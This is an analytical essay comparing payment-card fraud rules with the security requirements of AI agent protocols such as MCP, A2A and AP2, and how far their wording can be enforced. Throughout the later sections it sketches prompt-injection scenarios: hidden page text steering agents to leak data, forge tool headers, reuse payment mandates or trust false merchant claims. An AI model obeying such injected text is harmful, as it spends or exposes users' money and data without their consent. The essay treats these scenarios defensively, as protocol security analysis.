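A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every payment, so a thief who copies it onto a blank card has a working counterfeit. A chip uses a stored secret key to compute a new code for each payment, which the issuer can check. A thief who records one code cannot use it for the next purchase. But chip cards still had stripes, and a copy of the stripe worked in any shop whose terminal could not read chips.

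Until October 2015, the card issuer generally paid for counterfeit fraud in American shops. From 1 October, the shop or its bank paid if the counterfeit was copied from a chip card and the shop's terminal could not read chips. The issuer still paid if it had not put a chip on the card. This change, known as a liability shift, let shops keep their old terminals but made them cover the fraud that new ones would have prevented.

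Visa set out its plan for American chip cards in 2011, according to its *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019). For years the plan achieved little. Visa counted 766,000 locations that accepted chip cards in December 2015, up 872% in a year, which implies only about 79,000 at the end of 2014. That was less than 2% of all locations. Visa's figures also imply that fewer than 30 million of its American cards had chips then. Hardly anyone carried a chip card, so shops had little reason to buy terminals, and without terminals banks had little reason to issue more cards. The liability shift gave shops and banks a reason to switch to chips by the same date.

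Visa's later counts show how adoption continued. They were reported in ATM Marketplace's *Visa charts 70 percent drop in card present fraud post-EMV* (2018), PYMNTS's *Visa Finds Counterfeit Fraud Is Down 52 Percent* and other PYMNTS articles. The first two percentages are estimates based on the total number of locations in 2016.

| Date | Locations accepting chip cards | Share of all locations |
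|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | about 8% |
| December 2015 | 766,000 | about 17% |
| December 2016 | 1.81 million | 39% |
| December 2017 | 2.7 million | about 60% |
| December 2018 | 3.1 million | almost 70% |
| Spring 2019 | 3.5 million | about 75% |

Counterfeit fraud fell at the shops that accepted chips. Visa's headline figures were falls of 52% by the end of 2016 and 80% by the quarter ending in September 2018. These figures make its policy look more effective than it was, because a counterfeiter who can no longer use a copied card in one shop can try another. Across all shops, PYMNTS reports a fall of only 14% by the end of 2016, and a later PYMNTS article reports 48% by 2018.

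The 2016 figures allow a rough estimate of how much fraud moved between shops. Chip-accepting shops handled 49% of payments by value. If they had also started with 49% of the counterfeit fraud, fraud at the remaining shops must have risen by a little over 20% for the overall fall to be only 14%. This movement probably strengthened the rule, since each new chip terminal drove some counterfeiters towards shops that still had to pay for the fraud.

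The rule also penalised shops that were trying to comply. By early 2016 many had bought chip readers but could not switch them on, mainly because the certifications banks required were backlogged. Some sued, saying their fraud bills had risen sharply while they waited. In July Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging shops for counterfeit transactions under $25.

The liability shift applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and some shops would have replaced their terminals anyway. Still, after four years' notice fewer than one shop in ten accepted chips, and the number accepting them nearly doubled in the three months around the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the financial incentive.

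### Fraud moves online

Online purchases don't use the card's chip, so a thief who has the card number can type it in just as the customer would. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing about the October deadline, a speaker warned that after chip cards arrived in the United Kingdom, counterfeit fraud in shops had fallen by 56% but online fraud had risen by 64%.

The American data look similar. Gerdes and colleagues surveyed all the general-purpose card networks for 2015 and 2016. The table also includes the 2015 rate for remote fraud (online, telephone and postal payments), taken from a Federal Reserve (2018) presentation.

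| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person payments, by value, that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

In-person fraud fell by about $0.8 billion, while remote fraud rose by about $1.2 billion. Part of that rise came from the growth of online shopping, but the rate of remote fraud also rose, so growth alone cannot explain it. The fraud rate across all card payments barely changed. Gerdes and colleagues warn that two years of data support only limited conclusions, and the figures don't show how many criminals switched from one method to the other.

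Later data also raise doubts about the success in shops. In 2026 Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed examined fraud on American debit cards, using reports from large issuers. From 2015 to 2021, the counterfeit fraud rate fell only on "single-message" networks, which approve a payment and move the money in one step and have traditionally asked for a PIN. The rate on "dual-message" networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally relied on a signature, did not fall until between 2021 and 2023, and then only by $0.90, to $8.00 per $10,000 spent in person.

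These results are hard to reconcile with the 48% fall Visa reported across all shops. Visa measured dollars of fraud on credit and debit cards together and stopped in 2018, whereas Hayashi measured a rate for debit cards alone and continued for longer. Credit cards may have improved more, or counterfeit fraud may have partly rebounded after 2018. Counterfeit fraud probably did fall in the first years, because the Federal Reserve's survey also shows a fall. But the 80% figure describes the shops that were hardest to defraud, so it is a poor measure of the policy's effect on card users as a whole.

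A chip also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen card. In 2015, fraud losses were $3.99 per $10,000 on in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN, and $12.78 on those without one. The counterfeit rule rewarded shops for reading chips, whether or not they asked for a PIN, and losses from lost and stolen debit cards kept rising. By 2023, all in-person debit fraud came to $14.20 per $10,000 on dual-message networks, compared with $0.70 for cards in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

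### Several hundred controls and an annual visit

The same networks also use the same contracts to require companies that handle card data to protect it by following the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). According to Verizon's *State of compliance*, the version in force in 2020 had 12 main requirements, divided into 252 controls and 440 test procedures. As with EMV, the organization that writes the standard does not enforce it. The PCI Security Standards Council has said that, as a standards body, it is not involved in enforcing compliance.

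Assessors visit once a year. Verizon, which carries out such assessments, also collects the results of interim checks. The table shows the share of organisations that had every control in place at the interim check. The figures come from Verizon's reports, some by way of eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014), Digital Transactions, and Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

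| Year of assessment | Fully compliant |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.3% |

In most of these years, over half of the organisations were breaking a rule their contracts required them to follow. The changes in compliance may mean little, because the mix of organisations varied from year to year and Verizon does not claim that they were representative, but the low level of compliance is harder to dismiss.

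A low rate of full compliance does not mean that most companies neglected security. In 2020 the average gap was 4% of controls. A long list is also hard to satisfy completely. If an organisation keeps each of 252 controls working 99.5% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them are working on a given day is 0.995^252, or about 28%. A pass or fail verdict therefore cannot distinguish a careless company from a careful one with a single lapse.

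Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the organisations whose card data breaches it had investigated was fully compliant when the breach happened. This suggests that the controls are useful, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because nearly half of the organisations without a known breach were not fully compliant either, and investigators look hard for faults after a theft.

The networks had the same power over shops in both cases, so the contrast with chip cards comes largely from what they could observe. Every payment message records whether the terminal read a chip, so the network can assign the loss on each fraud separately. But a message from a shop that stores card numbers carelessly looks the same as one from a shop that encrypts them. The acquirer learns of the lapse at the next annual assessment, if the assessor happens to check that system, or after thieves have found it.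 These assessments did not make up for the networks' inability to observe how shops stored card numbers. That is probably not the only cause of the contrast, since a chip terminal is a single purchase, whereas PCI DSS takes work all year.

### Strong authentication in Europe

For online payments, the closest equivalent to the chip is 3-D Secure, another EMVCo specification. Before taking payment, the shop sends details of the purchase to the issuer. The issuer may approve it based on those details or ask the customer to confirm it, for instance with a fingerprint in the bank's app. If the issuer vouches for the customer, network rules generally make the issuer, rather than the shop, pay for any later fraud. Some shops still avoided 3-D Secure because every extra step makes some customers give up.

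The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, removed much of that choice. It requires "strong customer authentication" for electronic payments, using at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. For remote payments, the resulting code has to be specific to the amount and the payee, so a thief who obtains a code for an €80 pair of shoes cannot use it to buy an €800 phone.

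The law lets providers skip the extra authentication step for some payments, including small contactless payments, payments to trusted payees, and remote payments of up to €500 that a provider with a low fraud rate judges to be low-risk. A provider that uses one of these exemptions becomes liable for unauthorised payments. In 2024, providers authenticated 64% of card payments by value and 40% by number.

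The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraud on cards issued in the EEA at €3.30 per €10,000 in 2024, with €0.70 for in-person payments and €9.10 for remote ones. Within the EEA, payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. When the payee's provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, the rate was 17 times that of domestic payments.

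The factor of two may well understate the benefit of authentication, because providers are supposed to exempt safer payments. The factor of 17 surely overstates it, because even authenticated payments had much higher fraud rates outside the EEA than inside, so something other than authentication must account for part of the gap. Among bank transfers, there was more fraud on authenticated transfers than on unauthenticated ones, which the EBA and ECB attribute to providers authenticating the riskier transfers.

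Providers also have some freedom to decide what the rule covers. They reported that 26% of their unauthenticated remote card payments fell outside its scope. The two authorities consider this share high given their earlier guidance, and want to investigate whether providers are applying the law correctly. In the second half of 2024, unauthenticated remote card payments classed under "other" reasons lost about €16 per €10,000, twice as much as those exempted as low-risk.

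Criminals have meanwhile found that they can get around authentication by persuading customers to make the payment themselves. Such manipulation accounted for about three quarters of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, though for a much smaller share of card fraud. In these cases, the bank's system correctly verifies that the customer approved the stated amount and payee. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on fraudulent transfers. The EBA and ECB suspect that some banks treat every authenticated payment as one the customer authorised, which would mean using a check meant to protect customers as evidence against them.

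### Who writes the rules and who pays

Shops have long complained that the networks set liability rules that favor themselves and their banks. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* bases this charge on the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. Between 2011 and 2023, merchants' share of debit card fraud losses rose from 38.3% to 49.9%, while issuers' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. The coalition adds that merchants already prepay for fraud, because the fee they pay the issuer includes 0.05% of each payment to cover it. The networks also had aims besides security. One of Visa's three stated reasons for introducing chips was to speed up the adoption of mobile payments.

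It made sense for the networks to charge a shop for fraud that a new terminal would have stopped, because only the shop could replace its terminal, and it could avoid the charge by doing so. The growth of online shopping, where merchants bear more of the loss, probably explains much of the rise in their share of fraud losses. Remote payments grew from under 10% of debit transactions in 2009 to 34% in 2023. On single-message networks in 2023, merchants lost $12.80 to fraud per $10,000 of remote payments, compared with $1.20 per $10,000 of in-person payments.

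The liability shift worked well against counterfeit cards, but it did not help cardholders. Their share of debit fraud losses rose from under 2% to 21.8%, although they had no part in writing the rules and no terminals to upgrade. Total fraud losses on American debit cards also more than doubled as a share of spending, from $7.80 to $17.63 per $10,000, even though the networks got most shops to adopt the standard.

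### Conditions that agents may not meet

PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) recommends payments as a model for AI companies because payment standards turn broad questions of trust into testable technical requirements. PCI DSS did that too, and its tests kept finding lapses. The liability shift relied on more than testable requirements. Each fraud had a dollar value, the payment record identified the shop and the issuer, and contracts connected them so that the money could move. In the terms of the earlier incentive model, the chance that a shop without a chip terminal would pay for a counterfeit purchase was close to one.

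An agent's purchase of the wrong plane ticket can meet these conditions, particularly if the user signed a mandate stating what the agent was allowed to buy. Most of the harms people fear from agents don't meet them. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant send a user's private messages to a stranger, the loss has no agreed price. The tool that delivered the instruction may come from an unidentified developer who has no contract with the user or the assistant's maker. A network would then have no basis for deciding how much to charge back or whom to charge.

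## What agent protocols require in their own words

Agent protocols have no equivalent of a card network that can move a loss to the party at fault, so the force of their safety rules depends on what the specifications require and whether the program at the other end can check compliance. MCP's history is the most revealing because comparing its releases shows which rules the maintainers were willing to tighten. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July 2026 specification as the fifth release since the protocol appeared in November 2024.

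### One sentence in five versions

The first version of Model Context Protocol's tools page contained the rule that matters most in the password-file example: for safety, "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. The maintainers kept this sentence in all three 2025 revisions, from March (Model Context Protocol, 2025) to November (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and in the July 2026 overhaul. In December 2026, the Model Context Protocol draft for the next version, due on 30 March 2027, still used SHOULD.

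The editors have revised the page's security recommendations but left the part about people unchanged. In November 2024 the page gave clients five recommendations, such as confirming sensitive operations with the user, setting timeouts and keeping logs. The December 2026 draft has a sixth, about resolving references inside a tool's description of its inputs and outputs.

Model Context Protocol also uses a SHOULD for sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. It recommends that a human be able to deny these requests. The July 2026 release deprecated sampling, so this rule will probably disappear with the feature without becoming a MUST. A draft extension for file transfers, presented in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), has the host get the user's approval before sending a file. When no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file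 is sent.

A MUST would be awkward for hosts that run unattended. It would arguably make Claude Code's auto mode non-conforming, and Anthropic created both Claude Code and MCP. This is a decent reason to expect the SHOULD to stay, though it cannot explain the original wording, which is much older than auto mode.

### A "must" in lower case

The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification makes a stronger demand than the tools page. Hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and they must also get consent before exposing the user's data to a server. But "must" is in lower case in both requirements, and under the same page's rules, key words have their defined meaning "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals".

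A host that opens the password file without asking therefore breaks a lowercase "must" in the overview and departs from a capitalised SHOULD on another page. Only the SHOULD has a defined meaning. A customer could still argue that the overview binds hosts too, citing Leiba's point that text without key words may be normative, but would have to explain why the editors capitalised the weaker rule and not the stronger one.

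One of the lower-case duties falls on users, who "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". No program can check this, and the MCP specification states a few lines later that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It then uses capitals again for what implementers SHOULD do, including building consent flows and documenting the security implications.

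W3C had weakened its unenforceable "must" on location data to "ought to". MCP's editors instead kept "must" but changed it to lowercase, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the lowercase word for a guarantee.

The wording appeared in the November 2025 overview of Model Context Protocol and was still in the overview of 14 July 2026, two weeks before the release and nearly eight weeks after the maintainers had locked the release candidate, so it is not a leftover from an early draft. The 2026 overview did drop sampling, and with it a requirement, written in lower case, that users explicitly approve every sampling request.

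### What became stricter

The maintainers tightened several other rules. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists the issuer and header rules as new in July 2026. In the table, "none" means the version had no such rule.

| Rule | Nov 2024 | Mar 2025 | June 2025 | Nov 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human can deny tool calls | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Servers sanitise tool outputs | MUST | MUST | MUST | MUST | MUST |
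| Authorisation as a whole | none | OPTIONAL | OPTIONAL | OPTIONAL | OPTIONAL |
| With authorisation, servers accept only tokens meant for them | none | none | MUST | MUST | MUST |
| With authorisation, clients check who issued an answer | none | none | none | none | MUST, if the answer names an issuer |
| Headers naming the method and tool match the message body | none | none | none | none | MUST |
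| Servers prompt the user only during a client's request | none | recommended | recommended | recommended | MUST |

Authorisation determines which clients may use a server, and for what. Model Context Protocol (2025) made it OPTIONAL in March 2025, and it still is, but a server that adopts it must meet a long list of absolute requirements. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lists the current ones and builds on OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with" buttons.

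Suppose an assistant needs to read a user's files in an online storage service. Its client calls the service's MCP server and receives a refusal, along with the address of a document that names an authorisation server. The client opens that server's sign-in page in the user's browser. If the user agrees, the browser passes a code back to the client, which exchanges it for an access token, a string it sends with every subsequent request. The MCP server MUST answer an invalid or expired token with an error.

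The user gives this kind of consent on a page that the storage service or its login provider controls, so a host cannot easily fake it unless an agent operates the browser itself. But the consent covers a scope, such as "files:read", rather than a single call. If the assistant later tries to change a file, the server can refuse until the client returns with a token that includes "files:write". Within a granted scope, the server cannot distinguish a call the user wanted from one that a web page prompted.

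The token-audience rule stops the operator of one server from using a token at another. Without it, the operator of a malicious weather server could take a user's token, present it to a storage service that also accepts it, and read the user's files. According to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, clients have had to name the intended server in every token request since June 2025. The server MUST reject any token meant for another, and MUST NOT pass such tokens on. WorkOS adds that implementers still widely omit both steps.

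Issuer validation protects a client that uses several authorisation servers. The operator of a malicious server may try to trick the client into handing over a code issued by a legitimate server. Before opening the browser, the client MUST therefore record which authorisation server should respond. If the response identifies its issuer, the client MUST check that it exactly matches the recorded issuer and abandon the exchange if it doesn't. If the response doesn't identify an issuer, the client proceeds unless the authorisation server has advertised that it always includes one. In their post on the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explain that this attack is more prevalent in MCP because one client typically uses many servers.

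The specification currently says authorisation servers SHOULD include their names in responses, but doesn't require it, so the check doesn't protect users whose login provider omits its name. The maintainers expect a future version to change this to a MUST, and clients would then reject responses without a name. Chrome's developers introduced Certificate Transparency similarly, giving notice before Chrome began rejecting certificates that didn't comply. The naming rule is the clearest case in MCP of a SHOULD on its way to becoming a MUST, and clients can enforce it without relying on anyone's claim to comply.

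Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires each request to copy its method and, for a tool call, the tool's name into its headers. Gateways, which many companies put between their employees' software and the internet, can then read them without unpacking the message. Servers that read the body MUST compare it with the headers and reject a mismatch. Otherwise, a client could write "get_weather" in the header to get past the gateway and "delete_files" in the body, which the server acts on.

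The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal behind the rule justifies it mainly as a convenience, since gateways need to route traffic and limit its rate. But the rule also makes refusal easier for a party that neither makes the host nor runs the server. For example, a company can block a tool for its whole staff without asking each host's maker to cooperate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the MCP project, companies wanted this because developers had connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before anyone in charge of the company's systems could ask about them.

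The last rule in the table covers elicitation, MCP's term for a server's questions to the user. Previously, a server could send such a question over an open connection, and the specification only recommended tying it to something the client had requested. Now, when a server needs an answer from the user, it has to respond to the client's request with a result marked "input_required", and the client repeats the request with the user's reply attached. Servers MUST NOT send requests of their own. The protocol's design nearly enforces this rule, because a client that supports only the new version has no way to receive an unsolicited question.

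The maintainers write that every such prompt now traces back to something that users "(or their agent) started". A prompt still complies even if the agent started that activity because of a hidden sentence on a web page.

Servers can use these questions to require confirmation. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, looks forward to asking users before running a query that would delete data. The server can then block the deletion until it receives an answer, which gives it more control than when only the host could ask. But the answer is a field containing the word "accept", and the server has no way to verify whether a person or the host's model filled it in.

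### How far visibility explains the wording

Every rule in the table that became stricter concerns something one program can observe in another's messages, and the rule about people did not change. This fits the idea that specifications require what the other program can check, though the rest of the specification fits it less well.

In MCP, servers SHOULD authenticate their connections, but they don't have to. A requirement would be as easy to check as anything in MCP, since a server can detect immediately whether a request carries a token. But it would be wrong for some servers, such as a public weather service with nothing to protect.

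Sanitising tool outputs has been a MUST for servers since the first version of the specification, as have validating inputs, controlling access and limiting the rate of calls. A tester can check the other three, at least roughly, by sending a server malformed inputs, requests for somebody else's data, or far too many calls. There is no such test for sanitising, because the specification does not define a clean output. A server that returns a web page exactly as written is doing its job, and an instruction hidden in the page does harm only if a model obeys it. The host is better placed to judge the output because it has the user's request, but its duty to validate results before passing them to the model is only a SHOULD.

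For some tools, a check can replace the duty. A server can publish an output schema, which describes the form of a tool's results, and its structured results MUST then fit that form. If the schema allows only a number for the temperature, a sentence can't be hidden there as long as the client checks the result and passes on nothing else. This doesn't help with tools meant to return text.

Outsiders cannot observe compliance with some other MUSTs besides sanitising. Clients MUST consider a tool's annotations, the server's own description of how the tool behaves, to be untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. They also MUST confidentially store refresh tokens, which they use to obtain new access tokens. A server cannot inspect a client's storage, let alone check whether the client treats annotations as untrusted.

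A more cynical explanation is that the companies behind MCP make hosts and set themselves weaker requirements. The security list at the end of the tools page gives this some support, since it uses MUST for servers and SHOULD for clients. The later changes are evidence against it, because clients now have to name a token's audience, check issuers and write matching headers. The burden a rule imposes probably matters as much as visibility. An SDK can implement each of those steps once for everybody, whereas compulsory human confirmation would interrupt every unattended job. Since July 2026, a proposal for the core protocol has also needed a matching scenario in MCP's test suite before it becomes final, which will tend to favour rules about messages.

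The stricter rules on tokens, issuers and headers also apply only to HTTP connections. A server on the user's own computer often communicates with the host through stdio, a direct channel between two programs. Implementations using stdio SHOULD NOT follow the authorisation rules, and they have no HTTP headers to compare. The tool that opened the password file could well have run this way, and if it did, none of the stricter rules would have applied to it.

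### Did the 2026 revision shift the work to developers?

Akamai, which sells security services, warned before the release that building critical security boundaries was "now entirely up to the developers". SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* made the same criticism.

Under the 2025 versions of Model Context Protocol, a server could give a client a session ID, which the client's software attached to every later request. The server could store data such as a shopping basket under that ID. The new version has no sessions, so a server that needs to remember a basket returns an identifier such as "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model passes it back as an argument in its next call. If a developer numbers the baskets 1, 2 and 3 and the server does not check who is asking, anyone can open basket 2. The protocol's tools page advises servers to check the caller's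 authorisation every time, and advises servers that don't use authorisation to make identifiers hard to guess. But this advice is marked non-normative, meaning that it is not a requirement.

The maintainers consider it an advantage that the model can see the identifier, because the model can then carry it from one tool to another. This also creates a risk, because an attacker can use hidden text to instruct the model to pass on a basket's identifier. Most injected instructions could not reach a session ID, which stayed in the client's software.

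Confirmation questions raise a related problem. Along with its question, a server may send the client a string that records its progress, and the client returns the string with the answer. In the maintainers' example, the question is "Delete 3 files?" and the string decodes to a plain list of three file names. If the server uses the returned string without checking it, a malicious client can swap the names after the user has answered. The server's developer has to prevent this, for instance by signing the string.

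Akamai also expects phishing through MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers display interactive pages inside a conversation. According to the maintainers' post, hosts isolate these pages, and any action a page starts goes through the same consent path as an ordinary tool call. The protocol recommends that path for ordinary tool calls with a SHOULD but does not require it.

The maintainers justify the revision mostly on grounds of reliability and scale. Any copy of a server can now handle any request, so an operator can run many copies behind standard web equipment without a shared session store. There is also a security case for the revision. Akamai accepts much of it and credits the revision with removing session hijacking, unsolicited prompts and weak authentication methods.

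The two sides largely describe different developers. A company with a security team gets self-contained requests that it can filter with the equipment it already uses for other web traffic. The author of a one-file server loses a mechanism that kept users' data apart by default and gets optional advice instead. That probably makes carelessly written servers somewhat less safe, although an SDK could fix most of the problem by generating long random identifiers.

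None of this supports Syed's claim that MCP has no normative security requirements. Even without authorisation, a server that uses HTTP MUST check the Origin header, in which a browser reports the site a request came from, and refuse requests where it is invalid. This prevents a web page from sending commands to a server on the visitor's computer. Syed's claim is closest to true for a local server that uses stdio, where the main security requirements are the four loosely worded MUSTs on the tools page.

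### Permission and delegation in other protocols

The Agent Client Protocol, which the makers of the code editor Zed introduced in 2025, connects editors to coding agents. It is weaker than MCP on human approval. An agent MAY ask the user for permission before it runs a tool, so an agent that never asks still conforms. The editor MAY answer permission requests automatically according to the user's settings. By contrast, if the user cancels a task, the editor MUST answer every pending permission request with "cancelled". The editor can refuse a file operation that the agent routes through it, but an agent running as an ordinary program on the same computer can usually open the file directly.

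Agent2Agent (A2A) began at Google in 2025 and lets one agent give tasks to another without either seeing the other's memory or tools. In version 0.3, from July 2025, the receiving agent MUST authenticate every request. If it needs further credentials partway through a task, for example to use a tool on the user's behalf, it SHOULD pause the task in a state called "auth-required" while the first agent obtains them by some other route. A2A leaves each agent to decide what an authenticated caller may do.

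Delegation makes consent even harder to check than in MCP. Suppose a user asks a travel agent program to find a hotel. The program passes the task to a booking agent, which passes the payment to a third agent. The third agent can establish that the request came from the booking agent, but the task's standard fields do not show whether the user agreed to a booking, or up to what price, so it has to rely on the booking agent for both.

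## Agent payment protocols: signed authorisation in place of trust

A payment agent would not have to rely on the booking agent's word if it received the user's permission in a form that no agent in between could alter. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, attempts to provide this. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised, and on companies that refuse any payment the mandate does not cover.

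Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. It added purchases made while the user is away, as Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Mandate*. This version does not yet define how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another, so it covers one agent shopping for one user, a simpler case than the hotel booking.

### A pair of shoes for 95 euros

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes five roles. The shopping agent finds a product and assembles the order, and the merchant sells the product. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's card details and releases a payment token. The merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. No language model may handle the trusted surface's messages.

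A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has not yet arranged, and a closed one covers a single finished order.

Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most 120 euros and doesn't want to wait while the agent looks. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that lists two acceptable models, a quantity of one and the permitted shops. It also drafts an open payment mandate with a maximum of 12,000 cents and the same shops as permitted payees. Both drafts contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task. The trusted surface displays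 the limits, then signs both mandates after the user approves them with a fingerprint.

The user leaves, and the agent finds one of the two models for 95 euros. The merchant sends a signed description of the order. The agent's software computes a hash of this description, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the order changes. The software puts the hash into a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for 9,500 cents, and signs both with the agent's key.

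The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks that the signatures are valid, that the closed mandate was signed with the key named in the open one, that the shop is on the list, and that 9,500 is no more than 12,000. It then issues a token for this order. The merchant receives the token and both checkout mandates, compares the hash with the order it signed, and checks that the shoes are on the user's list. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The agent gets a signed receipt from each side.

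A user who is present for the whole purchase doesn't need open mandates. The trusted surface shows the final order at 95 euros, and the user approves the closed mandates directly.

The merchant can complete its checks without learning that the user would have paid 120 euros. If it knew, it might raise the price. A merchant that runs its own payment processor could still find out, because the token can contain the payment mandates.

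### What each company can refuse

| Fault | Who can refuse | Why the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The shoes cost 130 euros | Credential provider | 13,000 cents is over the signed maximum |
| Someone adds socks to the order after the agent has signed | Merchant | The new order has a different hash |
| The agent orders a model that is not on the list | Merchant | The order breaks the open checkout mandate |
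| A signature is missing or invalid | Merchant or credential provider | Nothing shows that the user set these limits |
| A mandate contains a kind of limit the software does not know | Whoever receives it | AP2 counts an unknown limit as a failed one |

A company that refuses a mandate MUST return a signed receipt with an error code. If the shoes cost 130 euros, the agent can ask the user to approve the higher price on the trusted surface.

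AP2's rule in the last row avoids P3P's mistake of ignoring unrecognised codes. It will make some harmless purchases fail when one company's software is newer than another's, but an agent can't escape a limit by wording it in an unfamiliar way.

These checks apply only to companies that use AP2. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* adds mandates to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which agents and shops use to exchange product lists and orders. If both sides advertise support for the extension, the shop MUST reject an order without a checkout mandate, and neither side may go back to an ordinary checkout. A shop that never advertises support can keep selling to agents without mandates. One of the eight most serious threats in Aviv and colleagues' study is a mismatch that silently switches off AP2's protection.

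AP2's rule against reusing an open mandate is also weaker than it should be. Suppose hidden text leads the agent to buy two pairs at 95 euros each, in separate orders. Each payment is under 120 euros, but the total is 190. The agent MUST NOT use the mandate for a second order unless the first has been rejected, and its maker is supposed to guard the signing key with ordinary code that prevents this. The credential provider receives both requests and could enforce the rule, but under AP2 it only MAY refuse the second. The absolute requirement therefore falls on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. For repeat purchases, a user can add a budget, and the provider then has to keep a running total.

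The text also contains errors that could undermine the price check. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives an example with a maximum of 100.50. A provider that followed the example could read the shoe buyer's limit of 12,000 cents as 12,000 euros. Two other passages contradict each other about which signature methods a merchant may use, a problem noted in UCP. Such mistakes are normal in a version 0.2, and test cases that every company has to pass would catch them.

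### Arithmetic instead of judgement

AP2 allows an AI agent to act as the merchant, the processor or the credential provider. But any validation that AP2 assigns to a role MUST happen in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model checking the price might be persuaded that 130 euros is close enough to 120. A line of code that compares the two numbers isn't affected by explanations, and it is small enough to test completely, as Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be.

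The other companies cannot observe whether anyone follows this rule, because a model that judges the mandate correctly produces the same receipt as ordinary code. Aviv and colleagues list checks that leave no proof among their 48 threats. A tester could send a provider many faulty mandates, and a single approved payment of 130 euros would expose it, but a model might reject the first thousand and accept the next. The provider still has a reason to comply, since any payment it approves over the limit leaves signed evidence against it.

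The rule covers only the checking. A language model still chooses the shoes and drafts the mandates.

### Whose signature it is

AP2 offers two ways to sign a mandate. In the first, a bank or another issuer gives the user a digital credential, the user's wallet signs with it, and merchants trust the issuer. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, and merchants trust that company to have asked the user first. UCP says the merchant in the second case "trusts the platform's signature implies user consent".

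One company may play several or all of AP2's roles, and the trusted surface may be part of the shopping app. The agent's provider MUST keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, but a merchant cannot check this. With this kind of signature, the merchant has to trust the agent's provider instead of the agent. This is still much better than a field marked "approved", because the signature identifies the provider, and merchants can stop accepting its signatures, just as browser makers stopped trusting careless certificate authorities.

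A signature from the user's own wallet removes the agent's maker from the chain, but it does not show that the user read the mandate. Someone who shops through an agent every day may well approve mandates on the trusted surface without reading them, as people do with other frequent prompts.

### A cart for $120 and a payment for $160

A bug report on AP2's GitHub page, *AP2 Human-Present*, described a gap in version 0.1. A merchant signs a cart with a red jacket for $120. A faulty or compromised shopping agent then prepares a payment mandate for $160, and the user approves both without noticing the difference. The specification called the two documents "bound" but did not say which fields had to match or who had to compare them, so the sample software could charge $160.

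Version 0.2 fixed part of this. Both mandates now contain the hash of the same merchant-signed order, so a thief cannot attach a payment mandate to a different cart. But the hash shows only which order the payment is for. The verification rules do not explicitly require anyone to check that the amount in the payment mandate equals the order's total. The credential provider could not easily check this, because it receives the hash, not the order.

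In the shoe example, a payment mandate for 115 euros could include the hash of the 95-euro order and still be under the user's maximum. An honest merchant would charge 95 anyway, and a careful processor might consider a token for 115 wrong for this order, since AP2 requires the token to be "appropriately scoped". An explicit rule that the two amounts must match would be easy to write and check, and the bug report proposed wording for one.

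### A bad purchase within the limits

Suppose the other model on the user's list costs 70 euros, and the shop that sells the 95-euro pair falsely states in its product description that the cheaper model has been discontinued. The agent relies on this claim and buys the more expensive pair, in a transaction where all the signatures are valid and no limit is exceeded.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), the first published attack study of AP2, explained that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that led to it. Its experiments were small, with ten trials of one shopping task on one model.

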